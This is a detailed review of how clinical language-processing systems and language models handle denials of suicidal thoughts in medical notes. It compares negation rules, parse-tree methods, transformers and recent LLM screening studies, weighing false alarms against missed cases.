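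The labels can hide errors too. Garg and colleagues point out that ScAN, a set of hospital notes hand-labelled for suicidality, combines its labels over a whole hospital stay. If a patient reports suicidal thoughts on Monday and denies them on Friday, a model that misreads Friday's note can still be right about the stay. ScAN also selects patients by diagnostic code, which probably leaves out many people who only ever answered "no" to a routine question. A single annotator assigned each label, so there was no second opinion on ambiguous notes.

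Error rates also depend on how a hospital writes its notes. A hospital that always writes "denies suicidal ideation", which NegEx can detect, would avoid the many false alarms that the template caused in Boston. Transformers may depend less on local wording. *Detection of Personal and Family History of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (2024) compared a transformer with a rule system on 1,101 notes from three health systems, and the transformer performed better and more consistently across them. However, the task was to find a history of suicidality, not to recognise denials.

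High accuracy at one hospital may depend on local templates. Edgcomb and colleagues also tried a method that scored each sentence by finding the five most similar sentences in their labelled visits. Its AUC was 0.970, slightly better than Llama 3.3's 0.962. If a hospital records denials with a template, the closest matches for a denial will often be other copies of the same line, so the method needs to do little processing of the negation. At a hospital with a different template, it would have no such copies to match.

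## What a denial of suicidal thoughts tells a screener, and what each error costs

A screening system can misread negation in two ways. If it reads "denies suicidal ideation" as a report of suicidal thoughts, it raises a false alarm about a patient who said she had none. If it reads "I do not want to be alive" as a denial because the sentence contains "not", it misses a patient who has just disclosed such thoughts. Making a model respond more strongly to negation cues could reduce the first error but increase the second.

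### Trading one error for the other

Suppose 10,000 patients have a note that mentions suicidal thoughts, and 1,000 of them affirm the thoughts while 9,000 deny them. The table compares the original system with two possible results of fixing it.

| System | Denials misread | Affirmations caught | False alarms | Missed cases | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 95% | 1,800 | 50 | 950/2,750 = 35% | 0.51 |
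| Fixed, same recall | 2% | 95% | 180 | 50 | 950/1,130 = 84% | 0.89 |
| Fixed, lower recall | 2% | 90% | 180 | 100 | 900/1,080 = 83% | 0.87 |

If the fix lowers recall to 90%, it removes 1,620 false alarms but adds 50 missed cases, or about 32 fewer false alarms for each extra missed case. The fix is worth making only if missing a suicidal patient does less harm than 32 false alarms. F1 can't be used to decide this because it gives both errors equal weight. It rises from 0.51 to 0.87 even if the fix does more harm than good.

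The extra missed cases would also be hard to notice. Staff who review the flagged charts would see the improvement in precision within days, but normally nobody reads the unflagged charts. A random sample of 100 unflagged charts would contain an average of 0.7 missed cases with the original system and 1.1 with the lower-recall version. A hospital would need a much larger sample to detect a doubling of missed cases.

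Precision also depends on the share of patients who have suicidal thoughts. *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide* (Hayward, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,000 referrals to general adult psychiatry and found suicidal thoughts in 76.4% of emergency patients and 33.4% of non-emergency referrals. If all the other patients had denied such thoughts, the original system's precision would be 94% for emergency patients and 70% for non-emergency referrals. The same rate of misread denials lowers precision far more in routine screening, where most patients deny suicidal thoughts, as in the Boston study of pregnant women.

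### What people said before they died

Everything above counts a denial as a correct negative. That is right if the question is whether the patient reported suicidal thoughts, but a hospital usually wants to know who is at risk.

*Clinical Correlates of Inpatient Suicide* (Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs, 2003) reviewed the charts of 76 patients who died by suicide in hospital or just after discharge. The charts of 50 patients recorded what they had last said about suicidal thoughts, and 78% of those 50 had denied having any. One day's notes on one patient record three denials before the patient's suicide, interspersed with descriptions of extreme anxiety, pacing and hopelessness.

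The study had no comparison group, so the 78% does not show that a denial is worthless. If 90% of similar patients who survived had also denied suicidal thoughts, denial would be less common among those who died, and so mildly reassuring. If only 60% of survivors had, a denial would be a warning sign. Busch and colleagues acknowledge that they needed a matched group to tell what a denial indicates.

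In *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019) pooled 71 studies of about 4.7 million people, 5,811 of whom later died by suicide. Suicidal thoughts had a sensitivity of 41% and a specificity of 86% for later suicide, so 59% of those who died by suicide had not expressed such thoughts at the earlier assessment, and neither had 86% of those who did not die by suicide.

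If a person expresses no suicidal thoughts, their estimated odds of suicide are multiplied by the ratio of these two figures, 0.59/0.86 ≈ 0.69, so a risk of 1% before the assessment becomes about 0.7% after it. Expressing suicidal thoughts multiplies the estimated odds by 0.41/0.14 ≈ 2.9, which would raise the same person's risk to about 2.9%.

These are rough averages. Sensitivity ranged from 0% to 97% across studies, and was 46% among psychiatric patients and 22% in other settings. Some people who expressed no suicidal thoughts may never have been asked about them, so the figures combine people who denied having such thoughts with people who didn't mention them.

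Reading negation perfectly doesn't help when a note records neither a question about suicidal thoughts nor an answer, which is common in some records. *Documentation of suicidality in connection with specialised healthcare for physical conditions* examined Swedish records from specialist care for physical illness. Only 24% of people who died by suicide had any suicidal thoughts or behaviour documented there in their last two years. About a third had seen a doctor in specialist care for physical illness in their last month, but most of that third had no suicide risk assessment.

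### Answering "not at all" on the PHQ-9

The ninth item of the PHQ-9 records every denial of suicidal thoughts as "not at all", so studies of the questionnaire don't mix patients who denied such thoughts with patients who didn't mention them. In *Risk of Suicide Attempt and Suicide Death*, Simon and colleagues (2016) followed 509,945 outpatients in four American health systems who had completed about 1.2 million questionnaires. People who had answered "not at all" accounted for 447 of the 1,145 suicide attempts (39%) and 28 of the 78 suicides (36%) in the 30 days after a questionnaire.

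Patients' risk still differed by answer. Over two years, the estimated risk of a suicide attempt was about 0.5% after "not at all" and 3.5% after "nearly every day". For death by suicide, the estimates were about 0.04% and 0.19%.

*Does Suicidal Ideation as Measured by the PHQ-9 Predict Suicide* reports a similar study of 391,492 patients of the US veterans' health service, followed for an average of about a year and a half. The table groups them by their first answer during the study.

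| Answer to the ninth item | Patients | Suicides | Suicides per 100,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 342,964 | 222 | 44.1 |
| Several days | 30,834 | 46 | 100.8 |
| More than half the days | 8,798 | 19 | 146.5 |
| Nearly every day | 8,896 | 23 | 175.5 |
| All patients | 391,492 | 310 | 53.9 |

The patients who answered "not at all" had the lowest suicide rate but accounted for 72% of the suicides, because they made up 88% of the patients. A denial is weak evidence of lower risk. It should lower a screener's estimate of a veteran's suicide rate by 18%, from 53.9 to 44.1.

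### Concealment and change

Some people with suicidal thoughts deny them. Obegi (2021), in *How Common is Recent Denial of Suicidal Ideation*, reviewed 22 studies of how often this happens. Roughly half do, according to the headline of a news report on the review, Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021). Obegi writes that patients often fear that others will shame them, accuse them of seeking attention or put them in hospital.

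Other research has found similar reasons. The veterans' paper cites a study in which veterans said they had hidden suicidal thoughts out of shame, because the thoughts were too private to share with strangers, or out of worry about the consequences. *Are you having thoughts of suicide?* surveyed 306 students who had had suicidal thoughts at some point. Nearly two-thirds said someone had asked them about suicidal thoughts, and stigma was the most common barrier to an accurate answer. The students reported being most accurate with mental health professionals, and wanting emotional support made them more willing to disclose. A denial in a note may therefore be better evidence when the patient was talking to a trusted therapist than to a stranger working through a checklist.

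A denial can also be true when the patient makes it but soon be out of date. In *Predicting short-term suicide risk*, Morgan (2021), a British psychiatrist, looked back at 12 of his own patients who had died by suicide. In half of them, intent to die had varied markedly, sometimes within a day, and they had denied suicidal thoughts during the better spells. In two later series of 27 and 18 psychiatric inpatients in Bristol, 52% and 61% had gone through a misleading improvement before they died. These series are small and have no comparison group, and patients who go on to recover also improve.

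Clinicians can give a denial a lot of weight. Psychiatric News (2018) describes a study of 128 people who had survived self-inflicted gunshot wounds, 29% of whom denied that they had attempted suicide. Psychiatric consultants found the circumstances suspicious in about 40% of these cases, for example because a witness gave a different account. Yet patients who denied an attempt were more than ten times as likely as those who disclosed one to go home rather than to inpatient care. Some of the injuries may have been accidents, and denying an attempt is different from denying suicidal thoughts. But if a denial can influence care this much, a system that wrongly records one could do serious harm.

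### Recording a denial and judging the risk

Many people who die by suicide have denied suicidal thoughts, but a clinician still needs to know what a patient said to judge what it means. If a patient reports suicidal thoughts on admission and denies them a few days later, she may have recovered, or she may be hiding them to get home. If a classifier ignores the word "denies" and labels both notes "suicidal ideation", the labels won't show the change in her answer that should prompt the clinician to ask which is true.

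The system should therefore record a denial as a denial, with its date, and leave clinicians to decide separately whether to lower the patient's risk level. Morgan does this in a draft letter to a family doctor. The letter states that the patient denied suicidal ideas that day, that the sources of stress seem to have gone and that the family is supportive, but it still rates the future risk as "uncertain" because the suicidal thoughts were recent. Morgan proposes this approach but has not tested it. He also defends asking about suicidal thoughts, arguing that critics expect one interview to predict a state of mind that changes from day to day.

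Other information can help a screener judge the risk. Busch and colleagues found that 79% of their patients had severe anxiety or agitation in their last week of life, and Berman, in *Risk factors proximate to suicide and suicide risk assessment*, also found anxiety or agitation in the records of most of 157 people who had died by suicide. Neither figure has a comparison with patients who survived. The veterans' study does have one, and it found that patients with moderate depression on the other eight items had a suicide rate about 1.9 times that of patients with minimal depression, after adjustment for the answer about suicidal thoughts and several other factors. Fredriksen, Gjestad and Walby (2022), in *High scores on the Montgomery-Åsberg Depression Rating Scale*, recommend intensive treatment and follow-up for acute-ward patients with severe depression and a recent suicide attempt, whether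 or not the patients report suicidal thoughts.

The separate judgement is unreliable. *Eight 'truths' about suicide* cites a British national inquiry into people who died by suicide after contact with mental health services. Of those with a completed risk assessment from their last contact, 83% were rated as low or no risk. This figure has the same base-rate problem as the 78% in the inpatient study, since most patients who survive probably have low ratings too. Still, it means that recording denials accurately won't make the resulting risk levels accurate.

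A more ambitious idea is to detect hidden suicidal thoughts from the rest of what a patient says. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Suicidal Ideation in Clinical Interviews for Depression*, tried this with 305 Cantonese speakers, using a program based on counts of words in different categories. The program identified participants at high suicide risk with an AUC of 0.76 from their answers to a question about worry over their health.

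However, the risk labels came from the participants' own answers when an interviewer asked whether life was worth living. Anyone who concealed suicidal thoughts would be labeled "nonsuicidal", and flagging them would count as an error. Only 13 participants were in the high-risk group. The study shows that people who admit to suicidal thoughts also talk differently about other subjects, but it does not show that the program can detect concealed suicidal thoughts.

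### The case for tolerating false alarms

The PHQ-9 data provide the strongest support for a low threshold. If a clinic follows up every patient who gives any answer other than "not at all", it reaches 61% of those who attempt suicide within a month, but fewer than 2% of the patients it follows up will make an attempt within two years. If it follows up only those who answer "more than half the days" or "nearly every day", it reaches about 35% of those who attempt suicide within a month, and about 3% of the patients it follows up will make an attempt within two years. Simon and colleagues point out that most suicidal behaviour occurs in the large group at medium risk, so a service that accepts only high-risk patients will miss most of it.

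That is an argument for flagging patients with milder or less frequent suicidal thoughts, but it doesn't easily extend to flagging patients because a program misread their denials. One could reply that these patients are also at some risk, so the extra attention is not wasted.

The veterans' figures show that misreading denials would do little to find patients at higher risk. Suppose a classifier misread a random 20% of the 342,964 "not at all" answers. It would flag about 68,600 more patients, of whom about 44 would die by suicide during the study, or 1 in 1,545. The rate would be the same among the patients who gave that answer and were not flagged. Among patients who reported at least some thoughts of death or self-harm, it was 1 in 551. Real misreadings are not random, but they tend to depend on the wording of a note, such as a colon before "denied", which has no obvious connection with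 risk. A clinic with time to see more patients would do better to choose them by their other symptoms or a recent suicide attempt.

False alarms also take up staff time. If checking a chart takes ten minutes, the 1,800 false alarms in the invented example take 300 hours to check, and the 180 that remain after the fix take 30. A less visible effect is alert fatigue, in which staff start to dismiss flags because so many are wrong. When two flags in three are false, staff could dismiss some of the 950 correct ones and miss those cases. Dismissing just 50 correct flags would cancel the original system's advantage in recall.

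A false alarm may also harm the patient. Someone who has truthfully said no may face repeated questions or an unnecessary emergency assessment. Fear of hospital is one reason people conceal suicidal thoughts, so this might make them less open later. Both harms are plausible, but none of the studies here measured them, so it is unclear how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case. The number must also depend on what a flag leads to, since a false alarm that prompts a friendly phone call is much easier to justify than one that sends the police to someone's home.

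Even a correct flag is a weak predictor of who will die by suicide. In the 29 long-term studies that McHugh and colleagues reviewed, 1.7% of people who expressed suicidal thoughts died by suicide over an average of about nine years. Hayward and colleagues also found only a very weak association between suicidal thoughts and suicide. A sensible response to most flags is therefore a conversation and an offer of help.

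### Two screening studies from 2026

Large language models also make both errors, although the good ones can interpret a whole conversation. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* (Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies. Language models screening for depression and anxiety correctly flagged 84% to 93% of people with the condition and correctly cleared 80% to 96% of those without it. A model that clears only 80% gives a false alarm for one in five people who don't have the condition, the same rate as the original system in the invented example. The review doesn't separate people who denied symptoms from people who never mentioned them.

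In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (July 2026), Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues reported a preregistered test, one whose plan was fixed in advance. They inserted 400 statements, some with suicidal ideation and some without, into psychotherapy and synthetic transcripts after 0 to 200 turns of conversation. Then 49 language models and eight clinicians judged whether suicidal ideation was present.

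The clinicians had a mean F1 of 0.86 both at the start of a conversation and after 200 turns. Scores fell in every model family as the conversations got longer, but eight of the nine proprietary models still did better than the clinicians at 200 turns.

The drop depended on the content of the earlier conversation as well as its length, and was largest in adversarial conversations. Repeating the instructions recovered a median of 89% of the loss in therapy transcripts but only 38% in an adversarial condition. This suggests that the loss occurred partly because the models followed the instructions less closely, and that a screening tool for long conversations should repeat the instructions.

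The test provides limited evidence about denials, because a statement without suicidal ideation could be about something else entirely. F1 also combines the two errors, so a fall in F1 could come from more false alarms, more missed cases or both. A crisis service would raise its threshold to reduce false alarms but lower it to reduce missed cases.

The other study concerns missed cases. In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026) gave five language models the transcripts of 555 interviews about stressful experiences. The interviewers did not ask about psychiatric symptoms. The models judged whether each person had depression, an anxiety disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or any current disorder. The correct answers came from separate structured diagnostic interviews.

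GPT-4.1 Mini had the best accuracy for depression, at 86%, but answering "no" every time would have scored 85.4%, because only 14.6% of the participants had depression. For anxiety disorders, its accuracy was 72%, slightly below the 73% from always answering "no".

The model also wrote a short rationale for each answer. Zhu and colleagues counted the words in these rationales that referred to symptoms, impaired functioning and protective context, such as coping well or having supportive friends. They used regression to estimate how each count related to the model's answers and to the true diagnoses. The table shows the coefficients for protective context. A negative coefficient means that more words about protective context went with fewer positive answers or diagnoses.

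| Condition | GPT-4.1 Mini's positive answers | True diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety disorder | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| Depression | −0.78 | −0.48 |
| PTSD | −0.35 | −0.18 |
| Any current disorder | −0.48 | −0.15 |

Protective context was associated with fewer true diagnoses, so giving it some weight was reasonable. The larger coefficients for the model's answers suggest that the model gave it too much. If so, the model might miss a patient who describes serious symptoms but also says "I have great friends", even with no negation cue in the transcript. But the model wrote both the rationale and the answer, and a rationale for "no" will naturally contain reassuring words, so some of the difference in coefficients would appear even if the model had weighed the evidence perfectly.

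Zhu and colleagues also conclude that the model often detected symptoms and then discounted them. In the PTSD cases it missed, its rationales contained an average of 6.34 symptom terms, compared with 4.67 in the cases it caught. However, the researchers counted these terms by matching keywords and describe no step to exclude negated ones. Their sample rationale for a "no" answer includes the phrase "no clear reports of persistent low mood, anhedonia, hopelessness". It contains three terms from their symptom list but reports none of those symptoms.

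The regression results fit this explanation for three of the four conditions. For anxiety disorders, depression and PTSD, more symptom terms were associated with fewer positive answers, as expected if the model justified a "no" by listing the symptoms it had not found. For the fourth condition, any current disorder, the association was reversed. At least part of the apparent discounting of symptoms may therefore come from counting keywords in a way that treated "no hopelessness" as evidence of hopelessness.

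## Do hand-written negation rules reduce the error?

The simplest remedy is to keep the symptom search unchanged and add a program that checks each match for a nearby negation cue. A plain search for "suicid" flags all 6,066 of the London sentences, 3,125 of them wrongly. Gkotsis and colleagues ran a rule-based negation detector over the same sentences and cut the false alarms to 172, a 94.5% reduction. The detector also wrongly cleared 208 of the 2,941 sentences with affirmed mentions (7.1%).

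### NegEx and ConText on one sentence

NegEx would process the invented line "Denies suicidal ideation but feels anxious, no increase in pain" as follows.

1. A vocabulary of medical terms picks out the findings: "suicidal ideation", "anxious" and "pain".
2. The list of negation cues picks out "denies" and "no".
3. The list of pseudo-negations contains "no increase", so the program discards that "no". Without this step it would mark the pain as absent.
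4. The remaining cue, "denies", gets a window of five words: "suicidal ideation but feels anxious". (Gkotsis and colleagues describe the window as six words, which makes no difference here.)
5. The list of stop words contains "but", which cuts the window down to "suicidal ideation".
6. The program labels suicidal ideation absent and leaves anxiety and pain as present.

In an early test on 1,235 findings from discharge summaries, NegEx found 77.8% of the negated ones. Gkotsis and colleagues report that 84.5% of the findings it marked as negated really were. *ClinicalBench* gives this precision as 94.5%, so one of the two citations must be wrong.

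ConText replaces the window with a longer, sentence-wide scope. *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts* explains that it also gives each cue a direction, so "no evidence of" applies only to what follows it and "was ruled out" only to what precedes it. Separate lists of cues cover other categories, such as findings that are hypothetical or about someone else.

ConText's longer scope helps with lists. In "Denies low mood, poor sleep, loss of appetite or suicidal ideation", the last finding begins nine words after the cue, so NegEx would leave it as present and raise a false alarm. ConText would mark it absent. But in "No side effects from the new tablets, feels suicidal most days", NegEx's five-word window ends before "suicidal", while ConText's scope includes it, so ConText would miss the case. Commas don't normally end the scope because that would cut lists off after the first item.

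Hand-written rules miss some sentences because no list of phrases is ever complete. *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection*, a comparison on radiology reports, found that NegEx took "No improvement of the tumor" to mean "No tumor". NegEx evidently did not treat "no improvement" as a pseudo-negation, so it applied "no" to "tumor". A program with the same gap would record "no improvement in suicidal thoughts" as a denial of suicidal thoughts.

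Templates cause a different problem. The radiologists in that study wrote lines such as "(−) fatty liver and (+) portal vein thrombosis". If "(−)" is not on the cue list, the program treats the fatty liver as present. Adding "(−)" as a forward cue fixes this error, but a ConText-style scope would then extend to the thrombosis unless "(+)" were set to end it. A forward cue would also miss "metastasis (−)", where the sign comes last. Signs and abbreviations made up 14% of the negations in these reports. The Boston false alarms on "suicidal behavior: denied" had a similar cause.

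### Climbing the parse tree

Gkotsis and colleagues tried to use grammar directly instead of approximating it crudely with a word window. They ran each London sentence through a parser, a program that groups words into phrases and phrases into clauses, producing a tree with the words at the tips. Their method starts at the word "suicide" or "suicidal" and works up the tree.

1. It prunes subordinate clauses that don't contain the word. In "He has suicidal thoughts, although he does not plan to act", the "although" clause goes, and its "not" goes with it.
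2. If the word is itself inside a subordinate clause, the method keeps only that clause. "He is not sleeping because he has suicidal thoughts" becomes "because he has suicidal thoughts".
3. It climbs through the surrounding phrases until it reaches a sentence boundary, looking for a cue that governs the word from a neighbouring phrase. A cue to the left of the word counts as negating it.
4. It counts the negation cues in whatever is left of the tree. An odd number means negated and an even number means affirmed, so two cues cancel out.

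The table sets the results beside those of pyConTextNLP, a lexical program in the ConText family, which used the NegEx word list.

| | Parse-tree method | pyConTextNLP |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed mentions read correctly | 2,782 | 2,733 |
| Affirmed mentions wrongly read as negated | 159 | 208 |
| Negated mentions read correctly | 2,794 | 2,953 |
| Negated mentions wrongly read as affirmed | 331 | 172 |
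| Accuracy | 91.9% | 93.7% |

The parse-tree method tends to raise false alarms, while the lexical program tends to miss affirmed mentions. Switching from the lexical program to the parse tree finds 49 more affirmed mentions but adds 159 false alarms, or about 3.2 for each extra mention. Gkotsis and colleagues welcomed this trade-off despite the lower accuracy because they wanted to find patients at risk. The ratio seems acceptable for a suicide screen, but it counts mentions rather than patients, and one patient's record may contain dozens of mentions.

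The second step may explain some of the 331 errors. Followed literally, it would reduce "He denied that he was suicidal" to "that he was suicidal", losing the denial. This is a guess from the description of the method, since the published error analysis covers only sentence length. Accuracy fell as sentences got longer, and a few "sentences" of more than 300 words were whole documents the software had failed to split.

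The word list mattered more than the choice between these two systems. The parse-tree method used only 15 cues. When Gkotsis and colleagues gave pyConTextNLP that list instead of NegEx's, its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 83.2%. The parse-tree method reached 91.9% with the same short list, so grammar made up for most of the missing vocabulary. However, the researchers chose the 15 cues after looking through the same data, which probably raised their method's accuracy a little.

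A cruder set of rules missed more of the real mentions. *Identifying Suicide Ideation and Suicidal Attempts in a Psychiatric Clinical Research Database* (Fernandes, Dutta and colleagues, 2018) used records from the same London trust. Its program looked for sentences containing both "suicid" and "ideat" and rejected a mention if the sentence contained a phrase from either of two negation lists. In a test on 500 mentions, 302 of them real, the program missed 37 of the real ones (12%), compared with 5% to 7% for the two systems above. It rejected 174 of the 198 mentions that were not real and wrongly accepted the other 24. Not all of the 198 were denials, and the paper doesn't count denials separately.

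To detect suicide attempts, Fernandes and colleagues trained a support vector machine, an older kind of machine-learning classifier, and then added rules to filter its output. The rules excluded phrases in which a negation came before the mention of an attempt, as well as headings such as "Past suicide attempts" and questionnaire items such as "Have you ever attempted suicide?", which the classifier had been flagging. Precision was 66.7% in an early check on 100 mentions and 82.8% in the final test on 500.

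That final precision is less impressive than it sounds, because 388 of the 500 mentions were real attempts and flagging all 500 would have given 77.6%. The finished system still flagged 79 of the 112 mentions that were not attempts. Nine mentions involved self-harm without a suicide attempt, and several of these contained an explicit denial, such as a patient who "denied that this was an attempt to kill himself".

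### Rules against transformers

Three studies compared hand-written rules with transformers on the same text. All three tested assertion classification, so they can help a hospital decide whether to write rules or train a model for a negation filter, but they don't show how a symptom classifier would behave.

*Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection* (2023) used 6,000 English-language radiology reports from a hospital group in Taiwan. The researchers fine-tuned nine encoders on 4,500 reports, used 500 for validation and tested on the remaining 1,000, which they selected with different keywords. ALBERT, one of the smallest encoders, performed best. The researchers also adjusted the rules of NegEx to suit the reports.

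*A Large Language Model to Detect Negated Expressions in Radiology Reports* (Su, Babore and Kahn, 2024) compares medspaCy, a toolkit that includes a version of ConText, with CAN-BERT on 2,800 terms from 984 American reports. CAN-BERT is a fine-tuned encoder, despite the paper's title, and appears to be the one van Aken and colleagues released. Its developers trained it on hospital notes from elsewhere.

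The Dutch study (2022) covered 12,419 terms in letters, radiology reports and general practitioners' notes. Its rule system was a Dutch version of ConText with nearly 400 patterns, and its transformer was RobBERT, a Dutch RoBERTa model, fine-tuned on other parts of the same collection.

The table shows error rates calculated from each paper's precision and recall for negation. In a screen, the third column corresponds to false alarms and the fourth to missed cases.

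| Text | System | Negated findings read as present | Other findings read as negated | F1 for negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese radiology | NegEx, adjusted | 4.2% | 4.1% | 0.921 |
| Taiwanese radiology | ALBERT | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.991 |
| American radiology | medspaCy rules | 20.5% | 23.7% | 0.492 |
| American radiology | CAN-BERT | 21.5% | 3.9% | 0.777 |
| Dutch notes | ConText rules | 10.8% | 3.1% | 0.857 |
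| Dutch notes | RobBERT | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.944 |

The encoder had a higher F1 than the rules in every comparison. In the American reports, however, it was no better at recognising negated findings, and scored higher only because it wrongly marked fewer other findings as negated. The rules marked 884 terms as negated and were wrong about 569 of them. Su and colleagues give examples of the errors but do not sort them by cause. Some may come from how negation was defined, because the annotators treated "No clear pneumothorax" as not negated, while a program that relies on the word "no" will mark it as negated.

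Definitions also account for much of the gap between NegEx and ALBERT in the Taiwan study. NegEx made 87 errors and ALBERT made 9, but 37 of the 87 came from speculative statements, which the study divided by whether they related to an abnormal finding. NegEx cannot make that distinction. Without those errors, its F1 would be roughly 0.95, still below ALBERT's. Of the rest, 21 came from cues that failed to trigger, for example because of the missing space after a list number that also caused errors in NegBio. Another 16 were mistakes of scope and 6 involved signs.

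Of the 331 findings that the rules wrongly marked as negated, the Dutch researchers classed 41% as scope errors, in which the rules applied a negation cue beyond its proper target to the rest of a long or badly split sentence. RobBERT made none of these errors. Another 36% were cases like "no further investigation of weight loss", where "no" negates the investigation rather than the weight loss. RobBERT made this mistake 32 times, compared with 119 for the rules.

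When the rules missed a negation, it was usually because the cue was not on their list. The most common such cue was a minus sign after the finding, which accounted for 51 of the rules' missed negations and 23 of RobBERT's. The three reviewers agreed only moderately on how to categorize the errors, so the share in each category is approximate.

Fixing a rule to prevent one type of error tends to cause the other. Adding the minus sign to the cue list would catch the negations it marks, but it would also turn "infection-induced disease" into a negated infection. Some fixes have almost no side effects. Adding the Dutch stop word *wel*, which means something like "but", would have prevented 18 wrongly negated findings.

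The rules did worst on the least structured text. On radiology reports, their F1 was 0.932, against 0.961 for RobBERT. On general practitioners' notes, which are short and full of shorthand, it was 0.732 against 0.931. Psychiatric notes are often closer to the general practitioners' notes than to radiology reports. The London results are much better than this comparison suggests, probably because clinicians negate suicidal thoughts in a few standard ways.

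In the Dutch study, combining rules with neural networks didn't reduce the error overall, although rules and transformers might be expected to make different mistakes. A majority vote on each finding by the rules, RobBERT and an older kind of neural network had an F1 of 0.936, compared with 0.944 for RobBERT alone. The two weaker systems outvoted RobBERT more often when it was right than when it was wrong. On discharge letters the vote scored 0.001 higher than RobBERT, a negligible difference. A suicide screen could instead clear a mention only when the rules and the encoder both call it negated. That would protect against missed cases but cause more false alarms, and the Dutch study didn't test it.

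These results depend on what text the encoder was trained on. The Taiwanese study also tested a version of NegBERT, an encoder designed for negation, that was trained on product and film reviews. Its F1 on the radiology reports was 0.393, while NegEx scored 0.889 without adjustment. After retraining on the hospital's own reports, NegBERT reached 0.981. The same paper cites a test in which RoBERTa's F1 for negation fell from 0.95 on text like its training data to 0.583 on other text. A hospital with no labelled notes may therefore do better with rules than with an encoder trained on the wrong kind of text. CAN-BERT's result suggests that training on clinical notes from another hospital falls somewhere in between.

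### Passing the labels to a language model

Rules can also prepare text for a large language model. *ClinicalBench* (2026) tested a system that extracts findings from a patient's notes, uses 122 hand-written patterns to give each finding an assertion status, and stores the findings as a network of facts. Thirty-one of the patterns, such as "denies" and "no evidence of", detect absence. To answer a question about the patient, the system retrieves the relevant facts and passes them to a prompted model, Claude Opus 4.6.

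The rules for detecting absent findings had an F1 of 0.97, about as good as a fine-tuned encoder on familiar text. This score is based on 51 absent findings, of which the rules caught 49. The physician who labelled the findings also built the system.

The table shows whether the labels helped the language model, based on its accuracy on some of the 400 questions. In the last column, the system also used keywords in the question to decide which facts to retrieve.

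| Question type | Questions | Facts without labels | Facts with labels | Labels and retrieval by question type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 110 | 66.4% | 89.1% | 75.5% |
| Uncertainty | 40 | 37.5% | 52.5% | 50.0% |
| Current state | 50 | 54.0% | 30.0% | 66.0% |
| Past conditions | 50 | 42.0% | 12.0% | 60.0% |
| Order of events | 40 | 55.0% | 10.0% | 55.0% |
| All questions | 400 | 50.0% | 46.2% | 60.2% |

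The labels raised accuracy on negation by almost 23 points but sharply lowered it on anything to do with time. Overall accuracy fell slightly, which could be due to chance. In the failures, the labels seem to have distracted the model. When asked about the order of events, it listed assertion labels, and it treated "history of depression" as meaning that the depression was over. The time and assertion labels were added in the same step, so the test can't show which of them lowered accuracy.

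The gain on negation is hard to trust because the automatic scoring checks whether an answer contains words such as "no", "denies" or "absent", without checking whether the answer negates the finding. A model given facts labelled "Absent" will naturally tend to use those words. A version of the system with no language model nearly always returned the message "No relevant knowledge graph edges found", and it scored 99.1% on the negation questions because the message begins with "No".

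The scores are also noisy. Two runs that should have retrieved facts for the negation questions in the same way scored 75.5% and 81.8%. Physicians reviewed some of the answers, but they compared the full system with the language model alone, so nobody has checked the increase from 66.4% to 89.1% by hand.

The rules also damaged the benchmark. The author first generated the reference answers automatically, using the same kind of assertion labels, and in an audit, 56% of the reviewed answers were judged defective. Of 78 faulty questions, 28 traced back to the rule-based labels. A typical error turned "history of heart failure" into a statement that the heart failure had resolved, although physicians use the phrase for a chronic condition that the patient still has.

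### Building clinical knowledge into a model

Some researchers add medical knowledge to a model by hand, such as the order in which a clinician asks about suicide. This is easy to confuse with adding negation rules, which describe how language works, for example that "denies" applies to the words after it. A model can have the medical knowledge without having any negation rules.

*Process Knowledge-infused Learning for Suicidality Assessment on Social Media* (Roy, Gaur and colleagues, 2022) uses the steps of the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard interview. The interviewer first asks whether the person has wished to be dead, then about active suicidal thoughts, and then about intent and plans. The researchers turned these steps into a decision tree, in which each path of yes and no answers leads to a label such as "ideation" or "behavior or attempt", and applied it to posts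 by 448 Reddit users.

The program has to work out the answers from the post. It turns each fragment of the post, *x*, and each question, *q*, into vectors and answers "yes" if

similarity(*x*, *q*) ≥ *θ*,

where *θ* is a threshold that the program learns separately for each question. If no fragment is similar enough, the answer is "no".

No step in this procedure checks for negation. "I have never wished I were dead" shares its topic and most of its words with the first question, so a similarity score could easily count it as a yes. A "no" usually means that the post didn't mention the subject. In one annotated example, the reason given for "no" is that there are no words indicating active suicidal thought. The tree therefore doesn't distinguish denying a symptom from not mentioning it, just as a yes-or-no symptom label doesn't, and it may send actual denials down the wrong branch. Roy and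 colleagues don't report how the tree handled posts that deny suicidal thoughts.

They do report overall results for six ways of turning text into vectors. The baseline predicts the label from the vectors without using the scale. The table shows results for the version that uses cosine similarity.

| Text model | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, with scale | AUC, baseline | AUC, with scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
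| Word2Vec | 75% | 83% | 69% | 78% |
| XLNet | 70% | 80% | 65% | 69% |
| RoBERTa | 67% | 70% | 62% | 64% |
| T5 | 67% | 72% | 54% | 52% |
| ERNIE | 68% | 75% | 62% | 69% |
| Longformer | 50% | 65% | 38% | 49% |

Accuracy rose for all six models, but T5's AUC fell from 54% to 52%, so it ranked posts slightly worse with the added knowledge, and not much better than chance. A different similarity measure raised T5's AUC to 64% but left RoBERTa's at its baseline of 62%. With so few users, a two-point difference could be noise. Word2Vec, the oldest and simplest of the six, did best, perhaps because the researchers had trained it from scratch on posts about suicide.

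A follow-up paper, *Process Knowledge-infused Learning for Clinician-friendly Explanations* (Roy, Zi and colleagues, 2023), added the nine items of the PHQ-9 and reported gains over the baseline of up to 14% on suicidality and 23% on depression. The best model on the suicidality posts was Text-Davinci-003, a large language model which the researchers prompted with each question from the scale. A prompted model can at least take "never" into account when it answers, but a similarity threshold has no explicit way to do this.

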